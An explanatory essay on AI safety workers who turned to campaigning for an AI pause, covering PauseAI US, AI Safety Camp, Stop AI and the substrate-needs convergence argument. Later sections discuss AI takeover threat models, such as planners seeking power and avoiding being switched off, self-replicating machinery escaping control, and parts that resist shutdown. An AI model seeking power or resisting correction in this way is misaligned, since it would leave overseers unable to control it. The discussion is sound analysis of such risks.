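# Leaving AI safety research or field-building to campaign for an AI pause

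## Who left what, and what the move cost them

Since 2023, a few people who worked on AI risk, or in the communities around that work, have begun campaigning to halt development of the most capable AI systems. The best known are Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, and Remmelt Ellen, a coordinator of the research programme AI Safety Camp. Their careers differ more than the label "left research to campaign" suggests.

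Technical safety research develops methods to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour fit what humans want. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Many AI companies do both kinds of research, which continues to cause disputes in the field.

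Field-building means recruiting, training and organising people to work on a problem, such as by running student groups, fellowships or research camps. Many AI safety workers came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find ways to do the most good. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long been one of the largest donors to both EA and AI safety.

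An AI pause is a halt to training AI systems more capable than today's most advanced ones. Proposed pauses differ in length and scope. PauseAI, the international group that PauseAI US is named after, wants a global pause, set by treaty, that lasts until it is safe to resume. Pause advocacy means campaigning publicly, protesting and lobbying for a pause. Campaigners call this public pressure on institutions the "outside game", and they call seeking change from within institutions the "inside game".

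In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, but the letter publicised the demand, and people began to organise around it. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. Goldman (2026) writes in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he took the name from the letter. Elmore also credits the letter, writing in *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, that after it she saw a way to act that nobody was trying.

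### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organised effective altruism groups from 2014 to 2020. She then researched wild animal welfare, the suffering of animals in nature, at the think tank Rethink Priorities. So the research job she left had nothing to do with AI, and her field-building had served effective altruism in general. When she asked for money on the funding site Manifund in July 2023, she wrote that she most lacked "expertise about ML [machine learning] and AI Safety". She did not think organising required it, because in her view the case for waiting does not depend on the technical details. She also wrote that she no longer considered wild animal welfare a promising cause and was ready to change course.

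We can therefore learn little from her example about how technical safety research looks to someone who has done it and abandoned it. She gave up her salary and, later, her community.

She asked for $85,000 to cover six months. Of this, $50,000 was salary based on Bay Area prices, including about a fifth for self-employment tax. Another $10,000 was for travel, $10,000 was for events, local transport, fees and supplies, and $15,000 was a buffer. At the time she was living on a one-off gift from a supporter that covered two months of expenses, and no other funder had committed. She acknowledged that her plans were loose, but she intended to get her bearings, help existing regulatory efforts coordinate, and possibly found an organisation. The activities she was considering included press articles, demonstrations and "stunts" such as suing AI companies. She wanted to cultivate what she called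 medium-information voters, who aren't experts but understand the main issues, as the average environmentalist does, and whose numbers give a movement political influence.

The organisation became PauseAI US. Elmore explained on its fundraising page that it is legally separate from the global PauseAI chiefly because it lobbies and has to keep closely to American lobbying law. By late 2024 it had a staff of three: Elmore, a director of operations, and an organising director who was visiting congressional offices in Washington. Salaries cost $260,000 a year, running costs were about $24,000, and events cost up to $15,000. The group had only enough money to last until the end of that December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor in AI safety, had made it several early grants but gave it nothing in the main round, which Elmore had not expected. A public appeal raised $100,000, more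 than a third of what the group needed for 2025. One supporter reported giving $90,000 in bitcoin through Manifund during the appeal, so most of the money seems to have come from one person.

A year later the group was financially more secure. Elmore projected a budget of $440,000, still with three staff, and set a goal of raising $1 million in 2026 to build a reserve and hire. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a $200,000 grant in May, the newest published figure and a little under half the projected budget. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them over its whole existence.

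The financial gamble of 2023 more or less paid off, though the group still depends on a few large gifts. The loss of standing was more serious. Late in 2025 Elmore wrote on the main effective altruism forum that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. Pursuing PauseAI had forced her to quit her job, she wrote, and eventually to give up a community that had been something like an extended family. The forum's moderators had reprimanded her for the way she criticised other members. She accused the movement of making a job at an AI company its highest ambition. She also accused Open Philanthropy of turning her down in 2023 to protect the AI company Anthropic, but offered no evidence for this in the post.

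Some of her readers doubted that the break was so complete. One pointed out that her posts on AI had mostly scored well over the previous two years, and that PauseAI US had ranked high in the forum's 2024 vote on where to donate, though just too low to receive money. Elmore replied that younger and less involved readers liked the idea of a pause, and that the opposition came from the core of professionals in the Bay Area. These can both be true, and her funding history does not settle how complete the break was. One individual seems to have supplied most of the money from the 2024 appeal, a few institutions gave grants, and Open Philanthropy gave nothing. Other readers objected only to her tone, including someone who had worked with her organising director and supported her strategy. She lost some support because of her position and some because of how she argued for it, but it is hard to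 tell from outside how much each contributed.

### Remmelt Ellen and AI Safety Camp

Ellen came from AI safety field-building, having co-founded EA Netherlands and helped launch AI Safety Camp, which brings together small teams to work on a safety project under a research lead. He then came to believe that no one could control a fully autonomous AI well enough to keep it safe, and that safety researchers were helping companies to look safe. He stayed at the camp but opened a project area for work on stopping or pausing AI, while his two fellow organisers continued to accept technical projects.

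His call for proposals asked for well-scoped projects that would help to restrict AI and that took other groups' grievances seriously, including those of artists and privacy advocates who object to the use of personal data, workers facing shoddy automation, and rural people living near data centres. He is still research coordinator of the camp's Stop/Pause area, according to his profile on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as Remmelt. The profile lists posts up to April 2026, including a fundraiser for the camp's twelfth edition.

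Ellen's turn seems to have contributed to the camp's money troubles, though accounts conflict. During an earlier shortage, one prospective funder wrote that Ellen was their main reason for not supporting the camp, and that without him they would have considered filling the gap themselves. The funder called stopping AI a reasonable aim but complained about Ellen's arguments that AI cannot be made safe, which they found incomprehensible, and about how he responded when people explained their objections. They also recalled three or four conversations in which people thinking of joining the camp had hesitated because of him.

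Ellen replied that people were dismissing his argument without giving reasons, and that anyone who saw a mistake in it should name it. A fellow organiser doubted that his views had affected the camp's quality, since each organiser chooses projects separately and Ellen had accepted none that this colleague would have rejected. A former participant had debated the argument with Ellen at length and thought it wrong, but he rated the recent camps highly and would rather fund another one than hope for a better replacement. None of them had measured the camp's quality. The claim that it declined is based on hearsay, and its defenders relied on their impressions as people close to the camp.

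Open Philanthropy had also declined to fund the camp. One commentator attributed this to politics, writing that it would be suicidal for the foundation to associate itself with Ellen's public stances. The head of the team that had evaluated the camp corrected this, saying that the leadership's involvement in protests had not been a factor in the refusal and was unlikely, on its own, to weigh much in decisions about similar training programmes. The commentator agreed to amend the text.

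The reasons funders gave for not funding Ellen had more to do with his theory of why AI must be stopped, and how he defended it, than with his protesting, though funders do not always give all their reasons.

### David Krueger, who kept his post

For a tenured or tenure-track academic, the choice between research and campaigning is less stark. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, where he works on robust and responsible AI. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI's dangers. He was a guest speaker at PauseAI's first conference, held in London in June 2025 for about 60 volunteers (*One year of PauseAI UK*). In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), written after the American midterm elections that November, he called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development and drew on new research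 of his own.

That research is about how to enforce a pause. With a team of 26 researchers, he proposes to stop making chips that can train AI models and to build "inference-only" chips instead, which could only run approved models. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to hide a large stock of old chips or make new training chips in secret. The team estimates that authorities could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing training chips.

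Krueger's research question comes from the campaign, and his professorship gives the campaign an authority that Elmore hoped in 2023 to get from her doctorate. Elmore had to raise her salary from sympathisers, but Krueger has not. Few people who might consider the same move have a post like his to fall back on.

### Quarrels over tactics

Elmore and Ellen ended up on opposite sides of a dispute about breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI, and they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI. Elmore has since complained that they practically stole her group's name, and the similarity does cause confusion. One effective altruist publicly blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk, then withdrew the accusation after learning that the protesters came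 from Stop AI.

Ellen became one of Stop AI's organisers. The group announced that it would blockade the entrance gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office with a peaceful sit-in on 21 October 2024. Its members expected to be arrested and planned to return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They reasoned that if a jury accepted this, they might be free to continue the blockade. Ellen did not expect a handful of people at a gate to stop AI. He saw the blockade as a way to harass OpenAI and draw public attention, after which many other communities would have to restrict the industry's data, labour and hardware.

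He also publicly criticized parts of his own group's press release. A colleague had written that experts put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 14 to 30 per cent. Ellen pointed out that the range combined figures from two different surveys, and that the smaller survey had self-selected respondents. But he defended the release's boldest line, which put the probability above 99 per cent. One reader warned him that people would notice only this number, and that it would make the group easy to dismiss.

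Other people faced the legal consequences. Wynd Kaufmyn chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, and in June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn, 68, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and failing to disperse. She is one of Stop AI's lead organisers, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

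In November 2025, before the verdict, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from a person linked to Stop AI. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Colleagues removed both founders from the group that year. In April 2026 it had five co-leaders, who said they were firmly committed to nonviolence and were still organising protests at AI companies' San Francisco headquarters.

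Elmore's group came under suspicion even though she refused to break the law. That same month someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reporters found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she spent part of the week answering questions about him. She told Goldman she felt smeared.

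Later in 2026 Elmore lost the support of the global PauseAI as well. It told supporters by email that it no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership, because it believed campaigners should condemn harmful actions but not people's characters. The email circulated on LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, where people who wanted a pause, or at least took the danger seriously, disagreed about it. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and critics cited her call for a "Nuremberg trial" of their employees, including safety researchers. Several commenters still thought PauseAI's rule was absurd, arguing that people's actions are the best evidence of their character. But a British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI's UK branch because Elmore's hostility seemed to represent the whole movement.

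The global PauseAI was also short of money during this quarrel. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, and its leaders had written earlier in 2026 that their funds would last only until October. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had stopped paying for advocacy of any kind, and blamed PauseAI US for a substantial part of the funders' anger. If that is right, other campaigners have lost funding because of Elmore's manner, even though they never adopted it.

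## The argument that advocacy has more leverage

When Elmore began campaigning, she called public advocacy the biggest opportunity then open to people worried about AI. This is a claim about leverage, or how much one more person's work changes the outcome. It can be true even if technical research is useful, provided that research already had many capable people and campaigning had almost none.

### Elmore's case in 2023

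Elmore published her case in September 2023. She started from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians will take seriously. She argued that before ChatGPT most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, so only the inside game could work, but that by 2023 they were listening. In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute that August, 76 per cent of American adults worried that machine intelligence might cause human extinction, and 82 per cent wanted to develop AI slowly and deliberately. YouGov had also asked about a pause in the week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and 58 to 61 per cent were in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated that poll and found 51 per cent in favour.

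Hardly anyone was turning this sympathy into political pressure. Elmore compared AI safety with animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with meat companies while others protest outside them or break into farms to film conditions. Companies are more willing to promise the negotiators reforms when the alternative is protests and break-ins. AI safety had many negotiators but no protesters. She thought public pressure would make a group such as ARC, which tested new models for dangerous abilities, less worried about AI companies shutting it out. Even clumsy regulation might help by causing delay. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to assess the environmental effects of a construction project, and some experts expected catastrophic AI within about five years.

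Campaigning is also cheap and draws on different people, as Elmore's own career shows, so a new campaigner need not mean one researcher fewer.

As evidence that campaigns work, Elmore cited the abolition of slavery, votes for women, Prohibition and the stigma against drunk driving. She admitted that nobody can easily prove what caused such changes. Her examples are also all campaigns that succeeded, and an estimate of leverage would have to count those that failed. That autumn, the forum user jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles suspected that reliable birth control had done more for women than campaigning had, and that cheap renewable energy would do more for the climate. He did credit activists with winning support for funding the research.

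Elmore chose "pause" as the message because she thought people would be unlikely to misread it in a dangerous way. "Align AI" takes a long explanation, and some alignment proposals involve making systems more capable, so a politician who half understood the slogan might support the wrong thing. "Regulate AI" could mean any of several conflicting policies. Under "Pause AI", companies would have to show that a system is safe before building it. People who worry mainly about jobs or misinformation can support it too, and campaigners can ask for it without drafting a law.

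The slogan is less clear than Elmore hoped. Miles pointed out that people could take it to cover all AI, including narrow systems that would save lives. Her essay had asked for a halt to developing frontier models, but she told Miles that she did mean pausing development and deployment.

### Comparing a campaigner with a researcher

We can write the disagreement as a formula. Let q be the chance of a pause, r₀ the risk of catastrophe without one, and r₁ the risk with one. The overall risk is then (1 − q)r₀ + qr₁. A campaigner who raises the chance of a pause by Δq reduces the overall risk by

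Δq(r₀ − r₁).

A researcher may reduce the risk whether or not there is a pause, but probably not by the same amount. If the cuts are Δr₀ without a pause and Δr₁ with one, the researcher reduces the overall risk by

(1 − q)Δr₀ + qΔr₁.

The following numbers are invented and only show how the comparison works. Suppose that a pause has a 5 per cent chance (q = 0.05) and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 10 per cent (r₀ = 0.3, r₁ = 0.1). One campaigner raises the chance of a pause by a tenth of a percentage point (Δq = 0.001), which reduces the expected risk by 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00020. One researcher reduces the risk by Δr₀ = 0.0002 without a pause and by Δr₁ = 0.0004 with one, because a pause gives the work more time to have an effect. The researcher therefore reduces the expected risk by 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.0004 = 0.00021, slightly more than the campaigner. If we halve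 Δr₀, the researcher's figure falls to about 0.00012, well below the campaigner's.

Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a factor of two, so two people who agree on the formula can easily reach opposite conclusions. Someone who believes, as Ellen does, that alignment is impossible will set Δr₀ near zero, and campaigning then comes out ahead for almost any values of the other quantities.

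The formula also leaves out part of Elmore's case. She expected campaigning to make milder regulation possible even if a pause never came. On these numbers, which job is better depends on side effects like this. If one campaigner cuts the risk in a world without a pause by 0.00005, another invented number, the total value of campaigning rises to about 0.00025. If campaigning raises that risk by the same amount, the total falls to about 0.00015.

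Data on actual costs is easier to find than data on actual effects. In a preliminary 2024 estimate, AI Safety Camp put its spending at $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher it produced. At that price, one annual PauseAI US budget of $440,000 would pay for about 15 to 37 researchers. Using the invented numbers above, PauseAI US would have to raise the chance of a pause by roughly 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points to match those researchers.

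This comparison probably makes research look more cost-effective than it is. The camp's figure covers getting people into the field but not their salaries afterwards, whereas the PauseAI US budget includes its staff. Some alumni would have become researchers anyway. One organiser said she was unsure how far the most successful of them owed their careers to the camp, although one alumnus thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without it. The camp is also unusually cheap. A former participant guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, a more selective full-time programme. Some of the camp's projects are about stopping AI, so not every new researcher should count towards research. However, the comparison also favours the campaign in one way, because its budget doesn't count volunteers' unpaid time.

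### Objections and replies

A pause might make AI more dangerous. If governments limit computing power while training algorithms keep improving, someone could later run the better algorithms on much more hardware, and capability could jump unpredictably. This problem, called a hardware overhang, raises r₁ in the formula, and if r₁ exceeded r₀, a successful campaign would do harm. Elmore accepted in 2023 that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She thought the extra time for alignment research outweighed this risk, and that governments could reduce it by controlling chip production or by raising the computing limit on a fixed schedule. Krueger's plan to stop making training chips would partly address the problem, because fewer chips would accumulate during the pause. Elmore later dismissed the objection as an excuse made on the industry's behalf.

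Carl Shulman, who researches AI risk, did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought a pause would achieve much more later, and that asking early would use up political capital better directed to government supervision and alignment work. He was more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore replied that campaigners cannot time a pause precisely, because they don't know how many years it will take to win support, and that people warm to an idea as it becomes familiar. This is an argument against waiting for the last safe moment, but it does not address Shulman's point about what else the same political effort could achieve.

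Elmore herself called polarisation the biggest danger. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would adopt the phrase "Pause AI" and his opponents would then reject anything resembling it. She thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. One reader found this answer cursory. He wrote that Congress had been sensible and bipartisan until then, and wondered whether Microsoft's executives would have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk if protests had begun six months earlier.

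Others feared that protesters would undermine people working quietly inside institutions. They worried that AI companies might stop cooperating with safety researchers, and that clumsy newcomers might offend officials in Washington. Elmore replied that in animal advocacy she had seen radical vegans make it easier for moderate ones to gain access. But another reader said people had refused to listen to his arguments because a vegan had once shouted at them.

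Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, blocked a motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This supports Elmore's argument, but it is a correlation from a single campaign about a problem the public had known about for decades. In 2018 Simpson and colleagues found that violent protesters lose support because they seem unreasonable. Elmore rules out violence but not hostility, which she thinks sometimes works when nothing else does.

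Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried about what campaigning would do to researchers. He sketched two futures, which he admitted were caricatures. In one, people fascinated by AI systems make technical progress, and better policy follows. In the other, the field becomes a gloomy protest movement whose members hesitate even to pay for ChatGPT. He feared that such a movement would see every partial success as false comfort and so oppose the most productive alignment research, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Much alignment work also makes systems more capable, and he wrote that researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove that theirs did not.

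Ngo also wanted AI to develop more slowly, and he was asking campaigners to mind their culture, not to stop campaigning. If he is right, a campaign lowers Δr₀ for every researcher it influences, which could easily outweigh what one campaigner achieves. One reader countered that technical work might advance too slowly to matter, while a mass movement might do for AI safety what environmentalists did for clean energy, which now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. Ngo replied that alignment is harder than clean energy to speed up with money because progress in it is harder to measure. The two cultures have coexisted at AI Safety Camp, at least. One of Ellen's fellow organisers there still thought alignment was probably possible, and welcomed Ellen's projects because slowing AI would give researchers more time.

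Miles could not bring himself to shout a slogan he only partly believed. At a protest outside Meta in 2023 he carried a sign reading "Careful Now". He thought a given policy had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse, so calling for it in public felt almost dishonest. According to jacobjacob's transcript of his talk with Elmore, he agreed by the end that a pause would be better than no pause, but still doubted that campaigning for one would improve matters, because politics so often produces the opposite of what people intend. Elmore answered that a slogan can leave out detail and still be true, since listeners mostly take away that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution.

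A few months later she made a more ordinary mistake. She had planned a general protest at OpenAI, but when the company revised its usage policy and took a Pentagon contract, she made the policy change the theme. Her press release confused the usage policy with OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of principles, which made the company's conduct look much worse than it was. She repeated the error aloud and came to half believe it. When she noticed, she spent hours tracking down copies, added a note to the corrected text and told the protesters' group chat. One protester still thought she should have changed the event more drastically. She corrected the mistake promptly and publicly, but several proofreaders had missed it, and it happened to favour her side.

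### The argument in 2026

By September 2026 most Americans wanted AI to slow down, but whether they wanted a pause depended on how pollsters asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) gave people four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

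A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* had put support at 67 per cent. The difference doesn't show that support has since fallen, because Verasight asked about a temporary pause, told people that some experts had proposed it, and tied it to stronger regulation. People seem to support a pause most when it is temporary and they aren't offered a milder option, but PauseAI's would be open-ended. Elmore overlooked this difference in 2023, when she cited a poll about a six-month pause to argue for an indefinite one. A milder demand is far more popular. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

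AI has become a polarised issue, but not in the way Elmore feared. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But Labow found that 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 per cent of Democrats. Landymore reports a similar divide over a pause, which 44 per cent of Trump voters and 58 per cent of Kamala Harris voters favour.

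In Congress, the demand for a pause has so far come mainly from the left. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both progressives, presented *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a way to review models, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. That is close to what PauseAI US lobbies for, although the pause would be national and would end once the agency was ready, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The bill would also make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of American policy.

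In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves the bill's chances, but Trump can still veto it.

The midterms are weaker evidence of support for an AI pause than they look, because people who vote against data centres may not support a treaty to halt training. Krueger argues that voters were asking for a pause on AI itself. He points out that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and that Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after campaigning for a moratorium on building them. But RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that only 14 per cent of people named negative views of AI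 as their top concern about data centres, while 18 per cent named water use and 18 per cent named energy use. Voters who block data centres to protect their water supply can still slow AI down, and Ellen's plan for a coalition of groups with separate grievances relies on that.

A few politicians have called for a pause on AI development, not just a halt to construction. Abdul El-Sayed endorsed one while running for the Senate (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause at the top of the Democrats' agenda in January.

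It is harder to show that campaigners caused any of this. A majority of Americans already favoured a pause in the spring of 2023, before PauseAI existed, so campaigners can't have created that majority. No pause followed in the next three years, but other things changed in that time. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill in the context of these calls for a pause from industry and government.

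Campaigners may have helped to make such statements respectable, as Elmore predicted. PauseAI US's 194 meetings with lawmakers may have influenced votes or speeches, but the number of meetings measures effort rather than results. To estimate the effect of campaigning, researchers would have to compare the lawmakers the group met with similar ones it did not meet, or survey the same people before and after a protest, as Social Change Lab did.

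In 2023, Elmore could say that almost nobody was making the case in public. That premise no longer holds, because senators and the heads of AI companies now make versions of the case. One more campaigner may therefore add less than in 2023, or may add more because there is now a bill to support and a new Congress to lobby.

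## The argument that alignment is infeasible

Some campaigners doubt that anyone can align advanced AI. If they are right, alignment research is almost worthless under the leverage formula. But people who call alignment infeasible can mean three things, and only one of them would make the research futile.

Ellen believes that alignment is impossible in principle. He learned the argument from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher he calls his mentor. The argument concerns AI that could maintain and reproduce its own hardware without human help, which today's models cannot do. If Ellen is right, nobody should ever build such a system, and research on aligning one will achieve nothing. PauseAI's pause would then never end, because it would never be safe to resume. Some research would still be useful, such as studying how to enforce a ban or checking the impossibility argument. Ellen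 has suggested that funders who bet tens of millions of dollars on a solution existing should spend a few million on investigating whether alignment is impossible.

Elmore's case depends only on the weaker claim that researchers will not solve alignment in the time left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 2022 that the field was not on course to solve alignment in practice, in time and on the first critical try, though he said he was not calling it impossible in principle. If he is right, a pause would make research more valuable by giving researchers years they would not otherwise have. Someone with a talent for research would then have a good reason to continue while others campaign.

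It may also be that researchers could solve alignment, but not while companies race, because a company that stops to make its system safe falls behind one that doesn't. This is a reason to work on treaties and enforcement, and perhaps for a company's safety researchers to move somewhere with no product to ship, but not a reason to give up research. A joint slowdown like the one Amodei called for would help, and nobody would first have to settle whether alignment is possible in principle.

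### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen and Landry's theory is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material that a system is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines or carbon-based molecules for living things. Will Petillo, who had interviewed Ellen about the theory, summarised it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Ellen helped to edit the summary. Petillo wanted to show only that the argument is plausible, and did not say whether he thought it was true. He divides it into nine steps:

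1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model and control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Among these effects will be new parts that push for growth more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours parts that grow over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Holding off this selection takes more control than any system can have.
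6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore ends up destroying all biological life, whatever goals its designers gave it.

A "part" here can be a piece of code, a chip, a factory or a new way of connecting any of these. Petillo compares the runaway parts to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of these cells, but a few resist and kill the host. For step seven, he points out that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Ellen accepts that the theory would apply little or not at all to workers bioengineered from living tissue, which would need roughly what we need.

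Most arguments that AI could destroy humanity rely instead on instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable planner may seek power as a means to its goal. Researchers could in principle prevent this by giving the system better goals or by making it accept correction. Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require the system to plan or want anything. Ellen compares it to the evolution of feathers, in which selection turned the hair-like growths on small dinosaurs' forelegs into wings, though the dinosaurs had no motive to grow them. On this view, good goals would determine only where the system starts, and selection would still change it from there.

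Petillo explains the difference by listing what standard alignment theory requires. Someone must know how to instil goals reliably and how to choose goals that the system's makers can accept. The makers must choose goals acceptable to humanity as a whole, and reckless developers must not displace the safe systems with unsafe ones. Ellen and Landry add that a safe system must stay safe as it grows and over the long term, which they think is impossible. Elmore's worry about time is mainly about finding the methods, the worry about racing is mainly about reckless developers, and neither depends on the nine steps.

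One critic doubted that the machines would have to ruin the Earth, since they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that a population of competing parts does not make decisions as a group. Some parts might leave, but selection would favour those that stayed and used the resources nearby.

### Why step five decides the argument

Ellen agreed when a reader called step five the main crux, and Petillo accepts that the conclusion fails without it. The other steps can be true of a system that successfully polices itself. In such a system, unforeseen changes would occur and some would favour growth, but the system would catch them in time.

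To support step five, Ellen compares two kinds of feedback, control and evolution. A controller senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, simulates what will happen, compares the result with what is safe, and corrects any deviation. It can correct only what it can detect and model. But any physical effect that helps a part persist or multiply will make that part more common, whether or not the controller has measured it, so evolution works on far more effects than a controller can. Ellen thinks greater intelligence widens this gap because it requires more parts, and the possible interactions between parts multiply much faster than the parts themselves.

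This does not yet show that evolution would prevail. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without tracking individual air molecules, because their movements average out. Petillo acknowledges this difficulty and asks whether the world is more like a gas, whose pressure is easy to predict, or like three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny forecasting errors grow exponentially. He offers this as an intuition and says that proving step five is beyond the scope of his summary.

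A simple model, which is not Ellen's, shows what a proof would have to establish. Let xₙ be how far a system has drifted from safe behaviour after n cycles. In each cycle the existing drift grows by a factor g, the controller removes a fraction d of it, and new errors add a fixed amount e. Then

xₙ₊₁ = g(1 − d)xₙ + e.

If g(1 − d) is below 1, the drift settles at e/(1 − g(1 − d)), and it never exceeds that level if it starts below it. With g = 1.5 and d = 0.5, for example, it settles at 4e. If the controller removes only a fifth of the drift, g(1 − d) becomes 1.2 and the drift grows without limit. Step five holds only if g(1 − d) eventually exceeds 1 for every possible controller, however much of its effort it puts into safety. Ellen is mainly concerned with errors the system never detects, for which d is zero. Such errors usually become easier to notice as they grow, though perhaps not soon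 enough.

One reader made much the same objection without the algebra, arguing that people keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by running them below their limits and adding backups, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than we are. Ellen agreed about existing engineering, but wrote that backups work in aircraft because the code is not constantly changing. He asked whether they would still work for an entire automated economy that was rewriting its own software and altering its hardware. Another defender of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had tightened their controls after two crashes. That is a good example of small oversights combining into a disaster, but it doesn't show that such failures must accumulate until nobody can contain them.

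The critic who mentioned the solar system also thought that Ellen had shown at most that alignment is difficult in practice. He thought some minds in some worlds would succeed and others would fail, and he saw nothing to show that every possible mind in our world would fail. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI. This is a sound argument for campaigning, but it no longer implies that research is futile, because research can sometimes overcome a practical difficulty. Another reader pointed out that people had dealt with the famous impossible problems of the past by either proving them impossible or solving an easier version.

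It is also unclear how long the process would take. One reader was willing to believe the proofs if they assumed infinite time, in which everything possible happens, but asked whether it would happen before the universe ran down. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising do not assume such timescales, and Ellen has spoken of decades or centuries, but neither derived a rate. The rate matters because any constant risk eventually becomes a near certainty. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction adds up to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a millennium. A proof that the total approaches 100 per cent would therefore be of little help in deciding whether to build the machines.

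One could also accept the whole theory and still object that if humans can work out that an aligned superintelligence will turn dangerous, so can the superintelligence, and if it cares about us it will shut itself down. Petillo thought this might work for a system still confined to a laboratory, which would only have to convince its operators that building it was a bad idea. But once a system had spread around the world, shutting it down might favour the parts that were hardest to switch off. Ellen added that selection could have taken over the system's decisions before it worked out that it would become dangerous.

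### The missing proof

A reader of Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof of step five. Ellen did not provide one, replying that the reasoning used an unfamiliar analytical language and that people had to spend a good deal of time on the premises before the formal version would mean anything to them. He had already written seven summaries and found that each needed long individual conversations before even a few patient people understood it.

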